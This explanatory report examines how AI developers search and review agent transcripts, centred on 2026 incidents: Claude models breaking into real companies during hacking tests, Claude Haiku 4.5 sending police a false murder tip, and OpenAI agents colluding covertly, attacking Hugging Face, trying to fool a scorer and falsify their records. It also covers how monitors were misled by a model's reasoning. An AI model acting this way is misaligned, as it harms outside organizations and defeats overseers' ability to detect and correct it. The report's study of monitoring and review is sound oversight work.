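A lawyer suing a hospital knows which patient's log to open and roughly which day to check, but someone overseeing AI agents often knows neither, because the harmful run may be one among hundreds of thousands. Critics of complete records say that nobody can read that much, and advocates reply that software can. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to find out whether software could read records on that scale.

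### How Anthropic found its own incidents

AI companies test how well their models can hack by giving them "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a simulated target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that certain exercises had no internet connection, but some did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built them, and Claude attacked real organizations. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

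Anthropic had the transcripts of these runs all along. The dates below come from its reports, starting with *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The dates for a false tip to the police come from a police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test |
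| April | The earliest of three further incidents takes place |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching its own transcripts |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes them |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
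| 9 September | Anthropic reports the January incident and a much larger search |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the false tip |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes the false tip |

Until the July review, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the exercises were connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the three victim organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic started looking only because another company had admitted to a similar problem.

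The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it found all three incidents in about a day. To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent searches the records, and this missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts, which included the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR, which was going to investigate.

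Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of sub-agents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). A first filter selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This case supports the argument for recording everything. Without the transcripts, Anthropic would probably never have learned what its models had done. If it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, as it does with some customers' data, those from the January and April incidents would have been gone by the time anyone looked.

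Critics can also cite this case, because the transcript of the January attack had been of no use to anyone for six months. Supporters of outside investigation can add that METR's involvement exposed a gap in Anthropic's search before METR had investigated anything.

In this case, Anthropic looked for evidence against itself and published what it found, which doesn't fit the theory that firms avoid reading their logs for fear of lawsuits. But Anthropic markets itself partly on safety, and its main rival had just made a similar disclosure, so other firms might not do the same.

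### What the reading would have cost people

The second search selected 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. At ten minutes each, reviewing those would have taken one person about 1.5 million hours, or roughly 770 years at 2,000 hours a year. Reviewing all 481 million would have taken about 40,000 years.

At ten minutes per run, one person would have needed almost 12 years to review the 141,006 runs in the first search alone. Ten minutes is also far too short to review runs like those in the four incidents, each of which involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model.

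The usual way around this is to review a sample. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it only had software review a sample of test transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling works well for estimating how common something is, but it easily misses rare events. Only six of the 141,006 runs were part of the three incidents, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic would have had to sample about 15,000 runs to have a 50% chance.

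So software has to do most of the reading, and people have to check what it flags. Suppose a program catches every harmful run but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Among the 141,006 runs, it would flag the six harmful ones and about 1,400 harmless ones, and a person could check them all in about six weeks. Among 481 million runs, it would flag about 4.8 million harmless ones, which is again too many for people to check.

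Anthropic had a similar problem with the simulated tasks it uses to train its models. Automated checks flagged faulty tasks, and a person had to rule on each one. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could deal with them, and Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

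### A false tip that two organizations had on file

The police tip came from a different kind of test, in which Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic, notes that the page contained no description.

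Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. The police then found their own record of it in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The summer search didn't find this, possibly because its first stage looked for signs of internet access, which the models in question weren't supposed to have. Haiku was supposed to be on the web, so a web address in its transcript would have looked normal. Anthropic may instead have been interested only in break-ins at that point. Either way, a search of 481 million transcripts for one kind of misconduct gives little assurance about other kinds.

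Checking the transcript against Haiku's instructions might not have worked either. Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, opening or using accounts, giving out personal details and sending anything "destructive". But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted by ABC News. A program applying these rules would have had to determine whether lying to the police counts as destructive. A reader would also have needed the text of both the web page and the message to see that the tip was a lie.

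Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other cases, such as models bypassing a fee or an access restriction to get data. Anthropic judges that all of them had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but partly because of a spam filter. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

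### Finding the way through one long run

Even after someone finds the right transcript, it can be too long to read. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Meridian Labs built a tool for this problem. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the tool on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents. Together they produced almost 13 million tokens of text, 89% of it from the sub-agents.

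At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading the record of that run once would take about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. Skipping the sub-agents' records would cut the time to under two weeks, but the reader would miss most of the work the agents did.

Transect arranges the run on a timeline, with one position for each output of the main agent. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as messages from the human operator or the points where the software condensed the conversation to save space. Others use language models to label what the agent was doing at each stage, using categories the reviewer defined beforehand. Each label links to the part of the transcript it describes. In the demonstration, the timeline suggested that the agent worked mainly on operational tasks and writing the paper, with little sign that it ever spent long developing hypotheses.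 A reviewer can see this in minutes, then check it against the relevant parts of the transcript.

Pilditch and colleagues warn that tools like theirs, which use a model to label transcripts, could end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". The model produces more text to interpret, it can be overconfident, and its mistakes can be hard to verify. The analyst also has many choices to make, such as which model to use and how to define the categories, and a different set of reasonable choices might give a different finding.

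Pilditch and colleagues' remedy is to keep the transcript, the settings and each model's individual answers so that others can re-examine them. Transect can also have several models label the same passage and report how far they agree. But the researchers say agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, since models can make the same mistake. Someone still has to check the labels against a reliable answer, usually an expert's.

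The built-in scanner for sub-agents sorts them by what the main agent asked them to do, which may not be what they did. In a run where sub-agents wrote 89% of the text, a reviewer who relied on those labels would know much more about the assignments than about the work. The demonstration also covers only one run and does not measure whether reviewers catch more problems when they use the tool.

### How well models spot what matters

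*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acting as a monitor can read an agent's record and pick out the decisions a user would want to check. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three tests, all about software, with 100 examples each.

- **SpecGAP** deletes several requirements from the document that describes a program. The monitor gets the program and the shortened document, and has to identify important behaviour that the document no longer mentions.
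- **SilentSwap** leaves the document alone and makes five changes to the program that contradict it, all of which pass the program's existing tests. For example, a score that should count only exact answers might now accept similar ones. The monitor has to find the changes.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents, cut off just before the programmer objected to something. The monitor has to work out which decision needed the user's confirmation. In one example, an agent's clean-up might delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.

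Only FeedbackTrace involves an agent's action record. The other two test whether a monitor can examine finished work, which is a useful but different skill.

The researchers gave eight models the same material, first raw and then organized by a program. For a session log, the program groups each user request with the agent's actions and replies, sorts these groups by task, and keeps a link to the original text. The program follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight models, where 1 is perfect.

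| Test | What the score measures | Raw material | Organized material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing requirements | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Finding the code responsible | 0.17 to 0.51 | 0.23 to 0.61 |
| SilentSwap | Understanding what changed | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Naming the decision the user objected to | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
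| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.61 |

The last row is the easiest to interpret because a simple program does the scoring. With the raw log, the best models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 55 of the 100 sessions. With the organized log, all eight models improved, and the best reached 61. That is a worthwhile gain for little effort, but the best model still cited no correct evidence in 39 sessions, which is too many for Reyes's firm to leave it in charge.

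Results were worse on longer logs. The researchers divided the sessions into thirds by length and averaged the results of three models. On raw logs, the share of sessions with a correct piece of evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. So the argument that extra length makes the important entry harder to find applies to software as well as to people. Logs in the longest third were typically about 86,000 tokens long, and the run in the Transect demonstration was 150 times as long. Long sessions may also be harder for other reasons, such as more complicated work.

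These scores may understate what the best available monitors can do. The eight models tested included Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, but not Anthropic's more capable Claude Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. The scores may also be too high, because two language models marked the answers in every row except the last, and one of them, GLM-5.2, is an earlier version of a model that was tested. Sun and colleagues averaged the two markers' scores to limit any favouritism, but Pilditch and colleagues' point about agreement applies to those markers too.

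FeedbackTrace also can't measure how well a monitor catches mistakes that people overlook. The correct answer is whatever the programmer objected to, so each example contains a problem that somebody noticed. The 40 customers' prices went out because Reyes didn't notice. A monitor might do better or worse on mistakes like that than it does on FeedbackTrace.

### Writing a short ledger first

If the records are too long, one solution is to shorten them before anyone reads them. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested this for the common case where a firm adopts a new rule and wants to know whether its agents have already broken it. Normally, a model would have to reread every stored run for each new rule.

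One model reads each run once and writes a "ledger", a factual account of what the agent did. Plain prose of about 1,100 tokens worked best. The model writes the ledger without seeing the rules that will be applied later, and is instructed not to pass judgement. A second model then receives the ledger and one rule, without the original run, and rates from 1 to 10 how suspicious the run looks.

The researchers tried this on 900 runs from three existing collections. In half of the runs from one collection, SHADE-Arena, the agent had secretly carried out a harmful side task. They measured accuracy by how reliably the reader rated runs that broke a rule higher than runs that didn't. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

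On four of eight groups of rules, a small model was clearly more accurate when it read ledgers than when it reread the runs. There was no clear difference on the other four. With ledgers, it did especially well on a rule that would suit an office agent, which forbids emailing anyone whose address the user never mentioned. It scored 0.84 on that rule, compared with 0.59 when it reread the runs and 0.63 for a larger model rereading them.

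A summary could beat the original most likely because small models lose track of details in a long transcript, which fits what Sun and colleagues found about length. A stronger model might need a ledger less.

Ledgers are also cheaper if the firm has more than one rule to check. In the SHADE-Arena runs, writing a ledger took about 32,000 tokens and checking a rule against it took 2,100, while rereading the run took 30,100. For k rules, the costs in tokens are therefore roughly

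ledger: 32,000 + 2,100k

rereading: 30,100k

Rereading is slightly cheaper than using the ledger for a single rule, but the ledger is cheaper for two or more. For eight rules, the ledger costs about a fifth as much as rereading. On a collection with shorter runs, it cut the cost for seven rules by only about half.

The method has weaknesses that matter for the 40 customers. Nagarajan and colleagues found that ledgers did badly on rules about the content of messages, could miss evidence inside long tool outputs, and were sometimes unreliable because they didn't record who took each action. A ledger of the office run would probably record that the agent emailed a price table to Halden Ltd after a block, but it might well leave out that the table covered 41 customers, since the writer had no reason to think this important. If it also failed to record who approved the email, nobody could check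 the rule against approving one's own request.

Some rules can be checked without a language model. A program that listed each tool call with its addresses, amounts and dates did better than the ledgers on several rules that forbid a single action, at least where the log included the details of each call. The larger model also did better on some rules when it reread the whole run, notably those that required adding up amounts or counting orders.

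A firm could therefore use ledgers to decide which transcripts to read, but it would be a mistake to discard the transcripts afterward. A ledger is one model's account of what another did, and nobody can check it without the transcript. Firms will be tempted to keep only the ledger because it takes up little space and contains less personal data.

### Stopping an action or finding it later

All of these methods are used to check a record after the event. Live monitoring checks it as the agent works, so it can prevent harm. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous, for its high-risk tests. If a model tries to escape the test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

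Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. The new live monitors caught them reliably. The safeguards it ships with Claude Fable 5, which it had deliberately left off for these tests, would have blocked all three incidents it reported in July. Another live check from its coding product would have blocked two of them.

A newer set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. The list of actions showed a model publishing a harmful package to a public website, but the reasoning made that look harmless. This suggests that a fuller record is not always easier to judge. Anthropic has since revised its own explanation of what the models were doing.

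These results are encouraging for live monitoring, but Anthropic ran the checks on incidents it already knew about. It is easier to build a monitor for an attack after seeing the transcript. A live monitor could overlook an action like the police tip, because agents ordinarily fill in web forms. A live check could have held every form for a person to approve, but somebody would then have had to read them all and might have approved some hastily, as Reyes did.

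Live monitors also have to act on only what has happened so far. When the office agent tried to send the price table a second time, a live monitor could have detected the earlier block and raised the alarm, but it could not have compared that run with thousands of others to see whether agents at the firm often did this. People who read the records afterwards can make such comparisons and ask questions that hadn't occurred to anyone at the time, as Anthropic did on 23 July.

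The booby-trapped package shows how automatic detection and later review of records can work together. The security systems of PyPI, the public software library where Claude had published the package, automatically removed it after about an hour, which limited the damage. By then, 15 systems had run it, and Claude had used credentials stolen from one company to get further into that company's systems. Anthropic did not learn that its own model was responsible until it searched the transcripts.

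## Who chooses what is read, and how the outcome colours the reading

Anthropic searched its transcripts in July 2026 because a rival had just disclosed an incident, and its own staff decided which runs to include. Such choices affect what readers learn from an action record, even when every line is true. People usually open a record only after something has gone wrong (selection by timing). The firm that holds it decides what outsiders may see (selection by custody). Someone also chooses the extract and the viewpoint from which readers see events (selection by framing).

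### The same care, judged by its result

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended badly. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They split the versions at random into two sets and did not tell the reviewers what the study was about. The reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

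In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

This matters for negligence because a court must judge what a careful person would have done with the information available at the time. In the office case, that means a careful manager at 10:03, before anyone knew about the leak. But nobody would have opened the log if the email had been harmless, so everyone who reads it already knows about the leak. If 65% of reviewers would accept a nine-second approval of a harmless email, a 31-point drop would leave 34% siding with Reyes.

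The effect on a court could be larger or smaller. Caplan and colleagues' reviewers applied their personal standards, while jurors get legal instructions and hear both sides. A fixed rule should also leave less room for bias, because whether Reyes approved her own request doesn't depend on what happened to the email afterwards.

A fuller log probably won't stop the outcome from colouring how people read it. One sensible reason to consider the outcome is that it may point to something the decision-maker knew but the record omits. Baron and Hershey (1988) removed that reason by telling participants they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Participants still rated the thinking behind medical decisions and gambles as better when things turned out well. Even those who said outcomes shouldn't count were influenced by them.

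OpenAI's staff now face this kind of judgement. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff traced the scanning to agents in a security test, which were using a store of software packages as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

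That may well be right, since the agents were already doing something nobody had authorised. But to judge the decision fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had handled and how many had come to nothing.

### What the harmless runs would show

Suppose Reyes's firm runs its agents 10,000 times a year and ten of those runs leak customer data. An investigator reads all ten and finds that in eight, the agent tried another route after being blocked. The retry looks like an obvious warning that the firm ignored. The invented figures below also cover the runs that nobody read.

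| | Leak | No leak | Total | Share with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retried after a block | 8 | 392 | 400 | 2% |
| No retry | 2 | 9,598 | 9,600 | 0.02% |

A retry came before 80% of the leaks, but only 2% of retries led to a leak. The investigator who read only the harmful runs could calculate the 80% figure but not the 2% figure.

The second figure doesn't necessarily help the firm. The table also shows that a leak was about 96 times as likely after a retry as without one. To prevent one leak, the firm would have had to stop and check about 50 runs. If each check cost $5, preventing a leak would have cost $250, and a court might reasonably call the firm careless for not checking. If each check held up an urgent order for a day, the firm would have a much better defence. Either way, the argument depends on the 392 runs that nobody had a reason to open.

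Lists of AI incidents have the same limit. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. These cases show that the behaviour happens, but a list of bad runs cannot show how often a given warning sign leads to harm.

### What police body cameras changed

Police forces have tried routine recording on a large scale. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) studied 2,224 officers in Washington DC, some of whom were randomly assigned cameras. The estimated effects on the use of force and on civilian complaints were very small and statistically insignificant.

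*Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 studies and found no consistent effect on the use of force. Complaints fell, but it was unclear whether officers behaved better or people complained less about the same behaviour. There were signs that cameras might reduce force where officers had less discretion over when to switch them on, which suggests that control of the recording matters.

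Police departments review little of their body-camera footage. ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, reported in 2024 that departments were turning to AI to search millions of hours of unreviewed video. If 1,000 officers each record two hours a day, watching it all once would take 250 people working full time. Supervisors therefore tend to look at footage after a complaint or a shooting. The lack of review may be one reason the cameras changed so little, though the Washington trial did not test whether more review would have helped.

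The camera's position affects how viewers judge intent. In eight experiments with 2,119 people, reported in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019), viewers were less likely to think an officer had acted intentionally when they saw an incident through the officer's body camera than through a dashboard camera. This was partly because a body camera hardly shows the person wearing it.

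An agent's transcript is somewhat like body-camera footage, because the reader follows events through the agent's own reasoning, while a gateway's log is more like dashboard-camera footage. In the office case, a reader who starts from line 5 sees an agent solving a problem with an attachment, while a reader who sees only the tool calls sees it send the same table again after a refusal. No comparable experiment seems to have tested whether people judge agents differently in the two formats.

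Software may have a similar weakness. Wijk and colleagues used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another instance of the model suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

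### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack also gave outsiders a rare chance to examine a developer's records. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits in July and August 2026. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free model use that they valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from its final week. Both sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, their main actions, their reasoning, how they worked together, whether they hid anything and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour.

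The agreement excluded some of the most important questions, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both matters were out of scope. The investigators also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own researchers too. METR had earlier called for outside experts to have access to both the models and the training data, and the access in this investigation fell well short of that.

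OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. In return, they could describe the terms and state whether any redactions mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

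The biggest problem with custody came from how OpenAI chose the transcripts. It first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in. To check for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the run that had produced each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the transcripts they had. OpenAI later found three more.

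The sample of 15 was small, but if the transcripts had contained 90% of the activity, the chance of finding six or fewer of the 15 would have been about three in a million. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and could trace 25% of them.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for runs that had used the board. This time the investigators could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection. Allowing for runs with missing parts, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they discovered the agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts only on the second-to-last day. They would have missed these attempts if the investigation had ended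 after two days, as scheduled.

There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead anyone. Searching for known steps in a break-in is a natural way to start, but it finds what the searcher already expects. The random check worked because the message board was a second record of the same events. But OpenAI also supplied that record, and had copied it after agents gained enough access to alter it. The investigators thought significant tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

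The investigators still established that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers to their test, and mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Cotra had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. The investigators' search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

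### Whether that was independent

OpenAI calls the investigation independent. Its critics reply that an investigation is not independent if the company sets the dates and questions, supplies the evidence and edits the result. They add that METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and consider the exercise an excellent precedent, partly because OpenAI readily gave them more data when they asked.

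Both assessments have merit. The investigators found and published a serious gap in OpenAI's evidence, which would be odd if the investigation were merely a publicity exercise. But the critics are right about the limits. The agreed scope probably protected OpenAI more than the redactions did, because readers can see where an answer has been redacted but can easily forget a question that nobody was allowed to ask.

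OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It had seen drafts of the investigators' report and used their findings, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, criticises the technical report for including almost none of the agents' own words. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the technical report also omits the exact prompt the agents received. The accompanying blog post does quote the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI chose the quotations.

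Both accounts describe an exchange in which an agent asked the others to approve or veto its plan to email a dataset's owner for access, and one of them vetoed it. OpenAI presents this as a sign that some ethical boundaries held. Wijk and colleagues identify the agent that vetoed the plan as 38148C. Elsewhere in their report, an agent of that name finds the exposed Hugging Face credentials and devises the malicious dataset that started the attack. They conclude that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did. OpenAI's extract is accurate, but it gives a much better impression of that agent than its full record would.

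Terms have varied since then. For a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports in October, METR's staff saw only the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees that month.

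But giving an investigator wider access doesn't guarantee that the public will see more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

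### Sampling, blind review and a copy held elsewhere

Random sampling is the easiest remedy for selection by timing. Reyes's firm could read every harmful run it knows about, plus a random sample of the rest. It should fix the sampling method before anyone looks at the records. For example, it could number its runs and promise to read those whose last two digits match any of five numbers drawn in a later public lottery, so that nobody could influence which runs are chosen.

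That would give the firm about 500 of its 10,000 runs. Around 20 of them would contain a retry, enough to estimate that retries happen in roughly 2% to 6% of runs. The sample would have only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten leaks, so the firm would still have to search for leaks separately.

Blind review addresses the bias that Caplan and colleagues found. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, recommends that an independent panel make a structured assessment of the process of care without knowing the outcome. For the office agent, reviewers could read lines 1 to 6 and the approval screen, mixed with similar material from harmless runs, and say which emails a careful manager would have approved.

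A court can't be blind to the outcome, because the customers have to prove they were harmed. But an expert witness could give an opinion before learning the outcome. Blinding is also harder when the record reveals the harm, as it would if an agent deleted a family's photographs. If the reviewer is an AI model, the firm can test it for bias by repeating Caplan and colleagues' experiment, giving it the same log with different endings and comparing the verdicts.

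Giving both sides the full record is still the best remedy for misleading extracts. Courts can order this, as they did with ChatGPT's logs, but outside a lawsuit the other side often has no right to see any of it. Hugging Face was unusually well placed because it had its own logs. It disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and published a detailed technical account in July, four weeks before OpenAI did. The 40 customers, by contrast, have no logs to compare with the firm's.

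They would benefit most from a sealed copy, made while the agent works and held by a third party. The firm could not then quietly leave out a run, and the third party could draw the random sample itself. In OpenAI's case, a copy outside the agents' reach would have settled whether they had altered the message board. Such a copy costs money and creates another store of private messages to protect.

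A sealed copy also needs a rule about who can open it. If opening it requires the firm's consent, the customers are no better off. A contract could let the third party release a run to anyone whose data appears in it, with other people's details removed. But the customers would first have to learn about the leak, and in the office case they would know only if Halden's buyer or the firm told them.

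## Whether a true record explains why an agent acted

Suppose the 40 customers obtain a sealed copy of the office log, with all eight lines intact, rather than extracts chosen by the firm. They can now see what the agent did, and they can tell whether it broke a rule if those lines include the right details. But to tell why it acted, they need a lot of information that no log contains.

### A missing field and an undecidable rule

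If line 7 of the office log omits the approver's name, the log cannot settle whether the firm broke a rule that customer data may leave only with approval from somebody other than the requester. Nian and colleagues prove the general point for rules that a machine can apply. Slightly simplified, their notation is:

- π is the rule and L is the log.
- F is the set of fields that the rule needs.
- S is the set of steps that could supply those fields.
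- R(s) is the set of fields that the log preserves about step s.
- ⊥ means "undecidable".

The proposition says that if some needed field is missing from every step that could have supplied it, the log cannot decide the rule:

(∃ f ∈ F)(∀ s ∈ S) f ∉ R(s) ⇒ π(L) = ⊥

The proof follows from the definitions. Deciding the rule takes every field in F, and f appears nowhere in the log.

In the office case, lines 1, 2 and 6 give three of the four fields the rule needs: the type of data, the destination and the requester. The log doesn't name the approver, so it can't show whether Reyes approved her own request, which would break the rule, or her manager approved it, which would not. A program given only this log has to return the same verdict either way, so any definite verdict would be wrong in one of the two cases.

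A firm can apply this test before its agents run. If five of its 20 rules depend on the approver's name and the log format omits that field, the firm cannot check whether its agents followed those five rules.

The proposition is a little too strict, because it treats every field as necessary in every run. If the email had contained no customer data, the firm would have complied no matter who approved it. The proposition also covers only what is in the log, but the customers' lawyer could ask Reyes under oath whether she clicked the button.

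Adding fields to the log helps much less to explain why the agent retried. A log could have a "reason" field, and line 5 more or less is one, but the agent fills it in, so it gives the agent's own account.

### Two explanations of the same transcripts

Anthropic faced this problem in its own hacking tests. On 30 July 2026, it described the three incidents it had found as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model. The company thought the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, since it had told them they had no internet access. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped its attack after recognising a real company.

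In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and instead blamed "biased reasoning", meaning that the models read evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and "recklessness", meaning that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The transcripts of the three incidents had not changed since July, but the company no longer took the models' statements about their beliefs at face value. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on them.

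The July report quoted Claude Mythos 5's remark that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and it criticised how far the model went. But it still treated the model's later statements that everything was simulated as a description of what the model believed.

For the September report, Anthropic tested those statements by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only three, about 1%, as such. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question in the rest. The comparison shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but it probably exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly and nobody had asked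 during the run.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model admitted that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to uploading the package, but in almost none when it published one. Describing the question as a private note that the operators would not read raised the share of admissions from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

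Statements like these also misled some automated and AI-assisted readers. One monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the written reasoning and about 50% when it was not.

None of this proves that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

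### Rerunning an agent from a recorded point

Resampling tests an explanation without relying on the model's account of itself. It works as follows:

1. Choose a point in the transcript shortly before the action in question.
2. Give the model everything it had received and written up to that point, and let it continue. A model's output is partly random, so do this many times and count how often it takes the action.
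3. Change one thing in the transcript, such as a tool result that indicates whether a website is real.
4. Let the model continue many times from the changed version, and count again.
5. Compare the two counts. If they are about the same, the detail probably made little difference to the action.

A continuation of more than one step also needs results for the new tool calls. Anthropic had another Claude model make these up, and used a language model to judge whether each continuation contained the action. The table gives some of Anthropic's findings for the three models it examined in depth.

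| Model | Behaviour counted | Change to the transcript | Before change | After change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Acts outside the test environment | Signs that the internet is real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Internal research model | Stops its attack within ten actions | Invented company name replaces the real one | 5.5% | 0% |
| Internal research model | Stops its attack within ten actions | Its reasoning now begins by stating that the target is real | 5.5% | 100% |
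| Claude Opus 4.7 | Acts against the real company's website | Registration record of a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Acts against the real company's website | Banner stating that access is not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Acts against the real company's website | Operator's note prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

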